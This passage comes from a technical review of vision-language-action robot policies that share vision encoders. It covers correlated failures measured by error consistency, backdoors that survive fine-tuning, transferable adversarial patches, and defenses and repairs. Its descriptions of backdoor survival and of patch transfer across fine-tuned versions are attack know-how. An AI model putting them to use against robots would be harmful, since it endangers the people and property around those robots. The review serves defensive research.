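Models without the backdoor succeeded about 95% of the time with the same object in view, so the object alone didn't cause the failures. Without the trigger, backdoored models succeeded 95.0% of the time on average, against 96.4% for normal models, a gap that few users would notice.

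This is the clearest evidence so far that related policies can fail in the same situations. The four models had learned different tasks, but all failed when the same object appeared because they had inherited the same defect. However, someone designed this defect to survive in models that inherit it, which is not true of a natural weakness such as SigLIP's response to printed words.

Most older backdoors survived much less well than the new one. Zhou and colleagues score an attack by how much the trigger lowers task success, and deduct points if the model also gets worse without the trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the new backdoor scored 95.3% on LIBERO, while three older methods scored 7.8%, 27.4% and 31.7%. On a real Franka arm with three tabletop tasks, the new backdoor scored 79.8% and the best-known older method scored 36.6%. They also report high scores (91.7%) for SpatialVLA, another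 open policy, in a different simulator.

They attribute the attack's survival to how unevenly fine-tuning changes a policy. In OpenVLA-OFT, the weights of the vision encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head. This may also explain why Lu and colleagues' patch worked so well on OpenVLA-OFT, whose encoders would have stayed close to OpenVLA's. A small change in weights can still noticeably change an encoder's output, so the ratio doesn't prove that natural weaknesses survive fine-tuning to the same degree.

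The backdoor extended beyond the vision encoder, so these results don't show that a defect planted only in an encoder would survive. They also don't cover the longer series of training stages that most encoders go through before reaching a robot. For example, a defect in Google's SigLIP 2 would have to survive training by Alibaba and then by NVIDIA to reach GR00T N1.7, whereas a defect in NVIDIA's finished base policy would have to survive only the robot developer's fine-tuning.

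## Do policies with the same encoder fail on the same occasions?

Two policies can have the same success rate, or the same drop in success rate when conditions change, and still fail in different scenes. For example, both can lose 15 percentage points when the lights dim, one because it misses mugs and the other because it misses plates.

A backup robot only helps if it succeeds when the first robot fails, so it matters whether the two fail on the same occasions.

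### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a statistic called Cohen's kappa to measure how far two systems' errors coincide. They call the result error consistency. Both systems must attempt exactly the same trials, and the researcher records only whether each one succeeded. Observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of trials in which both succeed or both fail. If the systems succeed at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

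$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_A\,p_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two policies each succeed in 80% of trials. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so unrelated policies would both fail in 4% of trials. Now suppose that they actually both fail in 12%:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A succeeds | 72% | 8% |
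| A fails | 8% | 12% |

Observed agreement is 0.84 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.68, so κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If the policies never failed together, agreement would be 0.60 and κ would be −0.25.

A positive κ doesn't require a shared flaw, because some scenes are harder than others. Suppose half the scenes are easy and half are hard. Each policy succeeds in 95% of the easy scenes and 65% of the hard ones, and their failures within each half are unrelated. Each policy still succeeds in 80% of trials overall, but they now fail together in (0.05² + 0.35²)/2, or 6.25%, of trials, and κ is 0.14.

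Shared training data can raise κ much further. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The highest κ was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and wiring and share no weights. On the cue-conflict pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between people and was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. The researchers consider consistent errors necessary for a shared strategy, but not sufficient to prove one.

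### Shared components outside robotics

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems that share components fail the same individuals. It divides the observed rate at which all systems fail by the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. In the example above, that ratio is 12/4, or 3.

They first tested shared training data, using loan and census records. Models for different prediction tasks trained either on the same people's records or each on a separate sample from the same source. The error rates were almost identical, but sharing records usually led to more joint failures. The effect wasn't consistent in every test, and it faded as the samples grew.

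Bommasani and colleagues' next experiment used CLIP, so it comes closer to the situation in robots. One model had to decide from photographs of celebrities whether the person wore earrings, and another whether the person wore a necklace. The researchers built each pair of models in three ways: training a simple classifier on frozen CLIP features, fine-tuning CLIP, or training the same architecture from scratch. The models trained from scratch had the most joint failures, although the researchers had expected them to have the fewest. The frozen CLIP models came next, and the fine-tuned ones had the fewest.

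The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's broader training helped the other models avoid them. If so, two robots' failures might be less alike with a pretrained encoder than if both robots learned everything from the same small set of demonstrations.

The order of the two CLIP methods fits the idea that sharing weights aligns errors. A policy with a frozen encoder, such as RDT-1B, resembles the first method, and OpenVLA resembles the second. In a test with the language model RoBERTa, the frozen model also gave the most closely aligned failures, though the team could compare only groups of texts, not individual ones. But a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged had about as many joint failures as full fine-tuning, so the share of weights two systems have in common may be a poor predictor of how many errors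 they share.

The resemblance to VLAs is only partial. The earrings and necklace models performed different tasks on the same photograph, while the robots here would perform the same task. A classifier also makes one decision per image, whereas a robot makes hundreds of movements and can recover from a bad one. Bommasani and colleagues didn't compare CLIP with another pretrained encoder, so they couldn't separate the effect of sharing CLIP from that of using any pretrained model.

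*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33%. In the larger set, a shared base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement and a shared developer added 6.6, after controlling for accuracy and other traits.

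More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. When both models in one pair, from Google and Writer, were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two. An undisclosed common origin is one possible explanation, and the GR00T documents discussed earlier show how easily such a connection can go unmentioned.

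Kim and colleagues' study is further from the case of a shared robot encoder than the CLIP experiment is. It compared whole models that answer in text, so the part they share is often most of the system. Its measure also differs from κ, which counts two failures as agreement even if the systems made different mistakes. The equivalent for robots would be how often two policies reach for the same wrong object when both fail.

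### What trial-by-trial robot records show

The closest data for robots come from Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They ran OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5 on the same 600 LIBERO setups, which combine ten tasks, twenty starting states and three wordings of each instruction. They mainly studied the path of the robot's hand and don't report κ, but their counts are detailed enough to calculate it for some pairs of policies.

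OpenVLA failed in 143 setups and OpenVLA-OFT in 196. Both failed in 64 of the same setups, compared with about 47 expected if their failures were unrelated, which gives a κ of 0.14. This overlap is probably not just luck, but it is no larger than the overlap produced by the easy and hard scenes in the invented example. Three of the ten tasks had no joint failures by any pair of policies, so the tasks did differ in difficulty.

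The failures of OpenVLA and UniVLA, which appears to have the same two encoders, overlapped even less. They failed together in 6 to 8 setups, with 5.5 expected by chance, so their κ is between 0.01 and 0.03. UniVLA failed in only 23 setups, far fewer than OpenVLA, and that difference limits κ to at most 0.23. For π0.5, which failed in five setups, and OpenVLA-OFT, the limit is 0.03, so that pair is weak evidence either way.

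Lin and colleagues then repeated the tests with corrupted camera images, changing the brightness, adding noise, shifting the picture and covering parts of it with squares. The table shows the total number of joint failures across all six pairs of policies, out of 3,600 comparisons at each level.

| Camera images | Joint failures expected by chance | Joint failures observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clean | 63 | 89 |
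| mildly corrupted | 53 | 84 |
| moderately corrupted | 250 | 344 |
| heavily corrupted | 1,891 | 1,906 |

Every policy received its own random noise and squares, so these extra joint failures can't come from two encoders reacting to the same corrupted image. They could come from scenes that related encoders handle badly, but scenes that are difficult for any policy would produce them too. All four policies appear to have an encoder descended from SigLIP, and we would need to compare them with a policy that doesn't have one to tell how much the encoder contributes.

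Policies that fail on the same occasion may still fail in different ways. The recorded paths of two policies were typically 1.2 centimeters apart when both succeeded and 4.4 centimeters apart when both failed. But failed attempts lasted more than twice as long, which gave the paths more time to diverge, and 64 of the 89 clean joint failures came from one pair of policies. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the figure for joint failures as exploratory.

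In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) found more overlap in failures in cluttered scenes, though they emphasize the differences. They put up to twelve extra objects around the target in 6,000 simulated scenes. CogACT succeeded in 48.0% of them, π0 in 47.0% and SpatialVLA in 24.0%. At least one of the three succeeded in about 67%, so all three failed in about 33%. If their failures were independent, all three would fail in about 21%, so the ratio of observed to expected joint failures, which Bommasani and colleagues use, is about 1.6.

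These figures also put a lower limit on κ for CogACT and π0. At least one of the two succeeded in no more than 67% of scenes, so both failed in at least 33%, which makes κ at least 0.22. Rasouli and colleagues write that CogACT shares only about 45% of its successes with π0. Read literally, that means at least one of the two succeeded in 73% of scenes, which is more than the total for all three policies. The 45% is probably a share of all scenes in which any policy succeeded, as the caption of their diagram suggests. In that case, κ is about 0.3.

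All three policies did worse in more cluttered scenes, so some of this overlap is again due to difficulty. The policies also failed in different ways. CogACT usually reached the right object but had more trouble grasping it, while π0 more often ended far from the target, which the researchers attribute to confusing it with other objects. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101 (2026)* reports a similar mixture on a real low-cost arm, where unstable grasps and repeated movements were common in every policy, but some policies recovered much better than others.

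Randomness limits any such comparison. When Lin and colleagues ran the same setups five times, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT repeated their movements exactly, but UniVLA and π0.5 didn't. Simulators can vary too. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published policy with its official seeds, and the scores on three tasks differed from the published ones by more than 27%. The paper suggests that small changes in lighting and shadows between runs may be the cause.

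Suppose a policy always succeeds in 70% of scenes, always fails in 10%, and succeeds half the time in the other 20%. Two runs of this policy would agree in 90% of scenes, and κ would be 0.69. A κ of 0.6 between two different policies would then be close to the κ between two runs of the same policy.

### Common demonstrations can align failures too

Policies with different encoders often learn from the same demonstrations, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 after both had learned LIBERO's tasks. They changed instructions or moved objects so that repeating the demonstrated movement was usually wrong. For example, when asked to put a plate on the cabinet, π0.5 might put the bowl there, as in its demonstrations.

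Out of 381 such trials, π0.5 followed a familiar demonstration in 69% and GR00T N1.7 in 73%. Their encoders descend from separately trained models. These totals don't show how often both policies followed a familiar demonstration in the same trial. Both could have done so in 42% to 69% of trials, and the figure would be about 50% if the two policies' behavior were independent.

There is better evidence that the demonstrations cause the habit. LIBERO lets a policy succeed by memorizing movements because each instruction usually comes with a narrow range of them. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement, and trained on the matching scenes together. After objects swapped places, π0.5 succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 36% for a comparison version trained for the same number of steps. On a real UR5e arm, success with objects in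 new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40, with 400 demonstrations in both cases.

The same experiments show why κ shouldn't replace the rate of joint failure. On one set of tasks with swapped objects, π0.5 succeeded in 34.2% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 2.2%. If both policies faced the same trials, they failed together in at least 63.6% of them, yet κ can't exceed 0.08 because GR00T failed almost every trial. The joint failure rate is more useful to someone choosing a backup robot, and κ is more useful for finding out why failures coincide.

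Sun and colleagues give another reason to be careful about crediting the encoder. Besides swapping encoders within one policy, they trained eight complete policies on the same demonstrations of 18 kitchen tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for four of them, with the number of tasks in brackets. The last column shows their own policy, which is built on DINOv3.

| Type of task | OpenVLA | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | DINOv3 policy |
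| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pick and place (5) | 24.6 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 33.2 |
| doors (5) | 47.2 | 55.8 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| drawers (2) | 51.0 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 79.5 |
| knobs (1) | 34.0 | 44.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 |
| levers (1) | 45.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 75.0 |
| buttons (2) | 61.0 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| insertion (1) | 51.0 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 63.0 |
| navigation (1) | 38.0 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 56.0 |

All four policies are worst at picking and placing and best at pressing buttons. Across the eight categories, the scores of π0.5 and the DINOv3 policy have a correlation of 0.93, although their encoders have no common ancestor. The correlation is 0.91 between π0.5 and OpenVLA, whose SigLIP encoders do have a common ancestor, and 0.95 between GR00T N1.7 and the DINOv3 policy. The differences between these correlations aren't meaningful, because there are only eight categories and four of them contain a single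 task. But policies can clearly have similar strengths without having related encoders.

Policies with the same profile could still fail in different kitchens. If trial records showed a high κ between π0.5 and OpenVLA, the next step would be to check whether the DINOv3 policy had an equally high κ with each of them.

### The missing experiment

To separate the encoder's effect from that of the demonstrations, researchers would have to vary both. A small version could use two encoders, SigLIP So400m and DINOv2, and two sets of demonstrations. Both sets would cover the same tasks, but different people would record them in different rooms. Training each of the four combinations three times, with different random seeds, would produce 12 policies and 66 pairs:

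| What the pair shares | Number of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| encoder and demonstrations (different seeds) | 12 |
| encoder only | 18 |
| demonstrations only | 18 |
| neither | 18 |

Every policy would attempt the same scenes, with the same starting positions, lighting and camera noise. Some scenes are hard for any policy, so even pairs that share neither an encoder nor demonstrations would have a κ above zero, and that value is the baseline. The encoder's effect is how much κ rises when a pair shares an encoder, measured once for pairs trained on different demonstrations and once for pairs trained on the same ones.

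| Result | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| κ rises whenever the encoder is shared | a common encoder aligns failures |
| κ rises only when the demonstrations are shared | the demonstrations align them, which counts against an encoder effect |
| κ is equally high in all four groups | difficult scenes or tasks explain the overlap |
| κ is close to zero even when both are shared | the policies vary too much between training runs for the test to work |

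A negative result would also need enough trials to be convincing. With 100 scenes, two unrelated policies with similar success rates could easily reach a κ of ±0.2 by chance. With 1,000 scenes, that range shrinks to about ±0.06. If the estimate then ruled out an encoder effect larger than, say, 0.05, a shared encoder would be a minor concern in scenes like those tested.

The researchers should run the experiment with both frozen and fine-tuned encoders. If sharing an encoder raised κ only when the encoder was frozen, robot training would probably be removing the common errors, or at least making them differ between policies. A third encoder, SigLIP 2 So400m, would help show whether an effect comes from the weights, since it has the same architecture as SigLIP So400m but different weights.

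Much of the necessary method already exists. Zhang and colleagues turned many VLMs into policies with one recipe, and avoided diffusion and flow matching because these made results vary more between attempts and between late checkpoints. That choice would also keep random variation from lowering κ. However, their recipe changes the whole VLM, so the language model varies along with the encoder. Sun and colleagues' design is more suitable because it lets them replace the vision encoder while keeping the same language encoder and action head. If they tested their encoder versions on identical scenes and kept the outcome of each trial, they could already calculate κ for pairs that share only demonstrations.

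With frozen and fine-tuned versions, the two-encoder experiment needs 24 policies. Testing each policy on 1,000 scenes would take 24,000 simulated attempts. Lin and colleagues collected 15,000 attempts, so this much testing is feasible. Training the policies would probably take more compute than testing them.

A study limited to ordinary kitchens might miss an encoder effect that appears only around printed labels. The test should also include the misleading notes and near-identical pairs of scenes proposed earlier, with the pairs chosen so that DINOv2 can tell them apart. If SigLIP policies trained on different demonstrations still failed together in those scenes, and the DINOv2 policies didn't, the encoder would be the likely cause. Recording which object each robot reached for would show whether the policies had also made the same mistake.

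## Can a weakness be repaired once for all the robots that share an encoder?

If robots inherit flaws from a common encoder, their makers might also be able to share a repair. Ideally, someone would fix the encoder once, and every robot built on it would load the new weights. Something close to this works for VLMs that keep CLIP frozen, and it partly works among robots that run the same base policy. Nobody seems to have tried it across policies from different makers.

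### A drop-in replacement for CLIP

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made FARE, the attack-resistant CLIP that appeared in the transfer tests above. They trained OpenAI's large CLIP further with this loss:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi_0(x)$ is the original encoder's output for photograph $x$, and $\phi(z)$ is the new encoder's output for $z$, a copy of the photograph with each color value changed by at most $\varepsilon$. Training first searches for the most damaging alteration, then adjusts the new encoder so that its output for that copy moves closer to $\phi_0(x)$.

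The search can also leave the image unchanged ($z=x$), so the loss is at least the squared distance between the old and new encoders' outputs for the clean image. Lowering the loss therefore keeps those outputs close, which is why a VLM can use the new encoder without retraining. The training needs no captions or labels, and used about 0.2% as much computation as training CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues put two versions of FARE into LLaVA 1.5 and left its projector and language model unchanged. They had trained one against changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step color scale and the other against changes of up to 4, which is also the limit for the attacks in the table.

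| Encoder in LLaVA | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Questions about text, clean (%) | Questions about text, attacked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE, 2 steps | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| FARE, 4 steps | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

The repair is real but partial, and the stronger version gives up a quarter of LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text.

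FARE's loss also preserves CLIP's other weaknesses. A photograph of a can with a note reading "mug" is an unaltered image, so the loss trains FARE to reproduce CLIP's embedding of it. The same is true of photographs with unusual textures and pairs of photographs that CLIP embeds almost identically. Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix do target printed words, but they wouldn't help most VLAs.

Later work has improved the trade-off between resistance to attack and ordinary accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on captioned web images instead of ImageNet. It reports that a base-size CLIP trained this way classified 56% of clean images correctly and about 34% of attacked ones, though the attacks changed colors by only one step. In one comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), FARE scored 67.1 on clean images and 40.9 under attack.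 A larger encoder trained on attacked images scored 72.4 and 57.8, close to the original CLIP's 75.5 on clean images.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a CLIP trained on attacked images from the start, because short repairs after training reduce accuracy too much. But an encoder trained from scratch won't necessarily produce the same features as the old one, so existing VLMs couldn't simply swap it in. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs strengthening too, but this matters little for VLAs that don't use the text encoder.

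Nobody seems to have published a robot policy that contains FARE. It would fit few policies in the inventory, since most use SigLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues expect their method to work on other encoders, so someone could make a resistant SigLIP. FARE's loss covers the single vector that CLIP compares with captions, but for a policy that reads patch tokens, the loss should cover every token.

### Why a repaired SigLIP might suit RDT-1B but not OpenVLA

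RDT-1B froze Google's published SigLIP, so the later parts of the policy learned from exactly those features. If someone repaired that checkpoint while keeping its features on clean images nearly the same, a robot's owner could load the new weights and expect the robot to work much as before. The owner would still have to test it, because even small changes to the features lowered LLaVA's caption score on clean images by 5% to 11%.

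If the policy did need retraining, this would take less compute because its encoder is frozen. Some of the small policies in *La-JEPA* (2026) learn from stored features, so the encoder doesn't have to run during policy training.

OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned SigLIP, and the later layers of the policy learned to use the altered features. Write $\phi_{\text{robot}}$ for OpenVLA's encoder, $\phi_0$ for Google's original and $\phi_{\text{rep}}$ for a repaired version of the original. Then

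$$\lVert\phi_{\text{rep}}(x)-\phi_{\text{robot}}(x)\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert\phi_{\text{robot}}(x)-\phi_0(x)\rVert-\lVert\phi_{\text{rep}}(x)-\phi_0(x)\rVert$$

Suppose robot training moved an image's features by 5 and the repair moved them by 1. The repaired encoder's features are then at least 4 away from those OpenVLA uses. Keeping the repair close to Google's original helps RDT-1B but not OpenVLA. OpenVLA's maker would have to retrain the policy with the new encoder and repeat the robot tests. Retraining could also undo the repair, since ordinary demonstrations contain no attacked images.

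A maker can instead repair the policy's own encoder. Xu and colleagues did this to protect OpenVLA from their own patch attack. Their loss resembles FARE's, but it uses OpenVLA's fine-tuned encoder as the reference and applies to the patch tokens. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites, calculated from their results for each suite.

| What the camera sees | Before repair (%) | After repair (%) |
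| --- | --- | --- |
| no patch | 25 | 27 |
| random noise | 47 | 27 |
| their own patch | 100 | 66 |
| two older patches | 97 and 97 | 78 and 61 |

The repair nearly removed the harm from random noise and reduced the harm from patches that weren't used in its training. It helped least on long tasks, where the policy still failed 91% of the time when the patch made for those tasks was in view.

Xu and colleagues also noticed that the patches look somewhat like robot arms. They suspect OpenVLA's encoder overfitted to the arm that appears in nearly all its training images. If they are right, part of the weakness came from robot training, and repairing Google's SigLIP could not have prevented that part.

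### Copying a repair from one policy to another

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, came closest to a shared repair. They repaired the encoder of a policy for one LIBERO suite and subtracted the old weights from the new ones. They then added the difference to the encoder of a policy for another suite:

$$\theta_{\text{target}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{target}}+(\theta_{\text{repaired}}-\theta_{\text{source}})$$

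This avoids the mismatch that replacing the whole encoder would cause, because the target keeps everything its own training added. The target also needs no further training.

Simply averaging two repairs worked poorly. The two sets of changes are almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.09), so their average is shorter than the originals, with a length of 7.8 compared with a mean of 10.6. Scaling the average back up to 10.6 raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on goal tasks, with patches in both cameras, from 76.6% to 95.4%. Adding both repairs at full strength made the change too large, and success fell to 74.2%.

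The table gives success rates before and after the stretched repair. The repair came from the spatial and object suites, and neither target suite contributed to it.

| Policy | Target suite | No patch (%) | Patch in view (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | goal | 79.2 → 74.4 | 0.0 → 59.2 |
| OpenVLA | long | 53.8 → 52.2 | 0.0 → 27.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | goal | 97.2 → 97.2 | 22.2 → 95.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | long | 93.2 → 92.4 | 10.0 → 79.4 |
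| π0 | goal | 93.8 → 92.8 | 49.6 → 89.8 |
| π0 | long | 81.0 → 75.8 | 32.8 → 71.4 |

On a real PiPER arm running π0, a printed patch cut average success on four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%. A repair copied from other tasks raised success to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% from repairing each policy directly. Each figure covers 400 trials.

The repair only protects against attacks like those in its training. When Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA's attention, the model's success rate with the copied repair was 2.0% on goal tasks and 0.8% on long ones. With a copied repair made with a broader training method, which also corrects disrupted attention, the rates were 71.8% and 43.2%. Attackers can also adapt to the repair. When the team recomputed the patches against the repaired OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate on long tasks fell from 79.4% to 46.6%.

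Zhang and colleagues copied repairs only between policies with the same base model, which therefore started from the same encoder. They didn't copy one from OpenVLA to π0. The SigLIP encoders in these two policies have a common ancestor, so researchers could try adding the SigLIP part of OpenVLA's repair to π0. This would test whether one repair can work for robots from different makers.

### Restoring the image before the encoder

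A repair placed in front of the encoder doesn't depend on the encoder's weights. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues built the network mentioned earlier, which restores damaged camera images, and trained it on pairs of clean and artificially damaged frames. Its loss combines per-pixel error, a measure of structural similarity, and the output of a second network that classifies images as restored or real.

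The same restoration network served both π0.5 and SmolVLA on LIBERO, with very different results. The table gives success rates without and with it.

| Image | π0.5 (%) | SmolVLA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clean | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 |
| random noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 |
| black square in the center | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 |
| water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 |
| black lines over 20% | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 |
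| black lines over 50% | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 |

π0.5 recovered almost completely, except under random noise, where restoration made it worse. (The paper's text lists this fall from 87% to 79% among the recoveries.) SmolVLA lost almost a quarter of its successes on clean images. In Meta-World, a second simulator, restoration helped SmolVLA with all five kinds of damage but lowered its success on clean images from 58% to 47%. The team suggests that small policies cope less well with the slight changes that restoration leaves behind, and proposes switching it on only when the image is damaged.

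Running the network takes 10 to 50 milliseconds and about 1 gigabyte of graphics memory. Training took 32 hours on one graphics card for LIBERO and 71 for Meta-World. Each simulator needed its own version, so a robot maker would probably have to retrain the network for each new setting. It also has nothing to correct when a clean image contains a misleading word, or when the encoder doesn't capture which way a handle points.

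Yu and colleagues restore images differently in ActFovea, a safeguard for an unchanged π0. They remove a semi-transparent pattern with arithmetic. If the pattern has brightness $Q$ and opacity $\alpha$, and the camera records $P$, the hidden brightness is

$$X=\frac{P-\alpha Q}{1-\alpha}$$

With $P=160$, $Q=200$ and $\alpha=0.6$, this gives $(160-120)/0.4=100$. ActFovea estimates $Q$ and $\alpha$ by comparing the image with a clean one from moments earlier. This method raised success from 49.3% to 90.3%. It can't work on an ordinary sticker, which has an opacity of 1, because the formula would divide by zero and the image contains no information about what is behind the sticker.

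ActFovea also compares the images with the robot's movements. If the camera keeps sending the same frame while the arm moves, the system can't restore the image and stops the robot, as it did in every trial.

### Checking the camera against the joints

A robot can measure where its arm is without looking. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, used this to detect patches that confuse a policy about its own arm. Their method has four steps:

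1. Software uses the joint readings, the arm's dimensions and the camera's calibrated position to work out which image squares should show the wrist and gripper.
2. It compares each patch token with typical tokens for the robot and for the background, and gives the token a share $w_k$ of the total "robot-likeness".
3. It measures the distance $d_k$ from each square to the nearest one where the arm should be, and computes $D=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k d_k^2}$.
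4. If $D$ is too large, it finds the squares most responsible and stops the encoder's attention from using them.

Suppose 80% of the robot-likeness is where the arm should be and 20% is on a patch five squares away. Then $D=\sqrt{0.2\times 25}$, or about 2.2 squares. If all of it is where the arm should be, $D$ is zero.

The table gives success rates without and with the defense, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

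| What the camera sees | OpenVLA (%) | π0 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no patch | 68 → 68 | 92 → 92 |
| VLA-Hijack patch | 2 → 62 | 21 → 89 |
| patch by Lu and colleagues' method | 0 → 63 | 76 → 92 |
| picture of an extra arm | 4 → 60 | 45 → 83 |

On a real WidowX arm running OpenVLA, a patch cut success from 19 of 20 trials to 5, and the defense raised it to 16.

The study also adds evidence that separately fine-tuned versions of a policy share vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues computed every patch on the spatial suite alone, yet OpenVLA's success rates on the other three suites fell from 53–73% to at most 10%. The public OpenVLA models for these suites are separate fine-tuned versions, so an attacker wouldn't need a robot's exact weights. Two of the three π0 patches transferred only weakly. The public π0 model covers all four suites, so its results may show transfer between tasks rather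 than between versions.

The defense needs no retraining, but each owner has to calibrate the camera and collect reference tokens from the robot's own encoder. The researchers used 1,000 frames per suite. Knocking the camera out of position also raises $D$, which could be a useful warning or a nuisance. A second real robot in view might also set off the alarm, and masking that robot could hide an obstacle.

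Attackers who knew about the check could lower $D$, but their patches then did little more harm than random noise. However, this defense would miss a note reading "mug", because the note doesn't change where the arm appears to be. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the defense can't catch attacks on how the policy sees objects.

### What makers would have to disclose

An owner who hears of a flaw in SigLIP 2 Large has to find out whether it concerns their robot. A useful record would contain four things:

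| Entry | What the owner could check |
| --- | --- |
| full name of the original checkpoint, with model size and image size | whether the reported flaw concerns this encoder's ancestor |
| hash of the encoder's current weights | whether two robots have identical encoders |
| every parent model, in order | which companies might have added or removed a flaw |
| whether each training stage changed the encoder | whether a repaired encoder could replace it directly |

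A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a hash can prove that two encoders are identical but not that they are related. The hash should cover the encoder alone, because the hash of a whole policy changes whenever a developer trains the action head. Storing the same weights at lower precision also changes the hash, so makers would need to agree on a format.

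Current model cards provide only part of this. Hugging Face has a standard field for a model's parent and displays hashes for large weight files, but those files usually contain much more than the encoder. NVIDIA's card for GR00T N1.7, for example, doesn't give the size of its SigLIP 2 encoder. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now cover machine-learning models and can record hashes and ancestors. A robot maker could use them if it listed the encoder as a separate component.

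Disclosure also helps attackers. Making Xu and colleagues' patch requires only the encoder's weights, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the name of a public base policy may be enough for an attack. Knowing the name of a distant ancestor is probably less useful, since the patches made on OpenVLA had little effect on π0.

For open policies, secrecy protects very little. Anyone can download the weights and compare the encoder with Google's checkpoints, so a missing record mostly inconveniences owners. Makers of closed policies have more to lose from disclosure, but even without the record, attackers could try adversarial patches made for the few popular base policies. These makers could share the record privately with customers and accident investigators, which would let owners trace a flaw without revealing anything to attackers.
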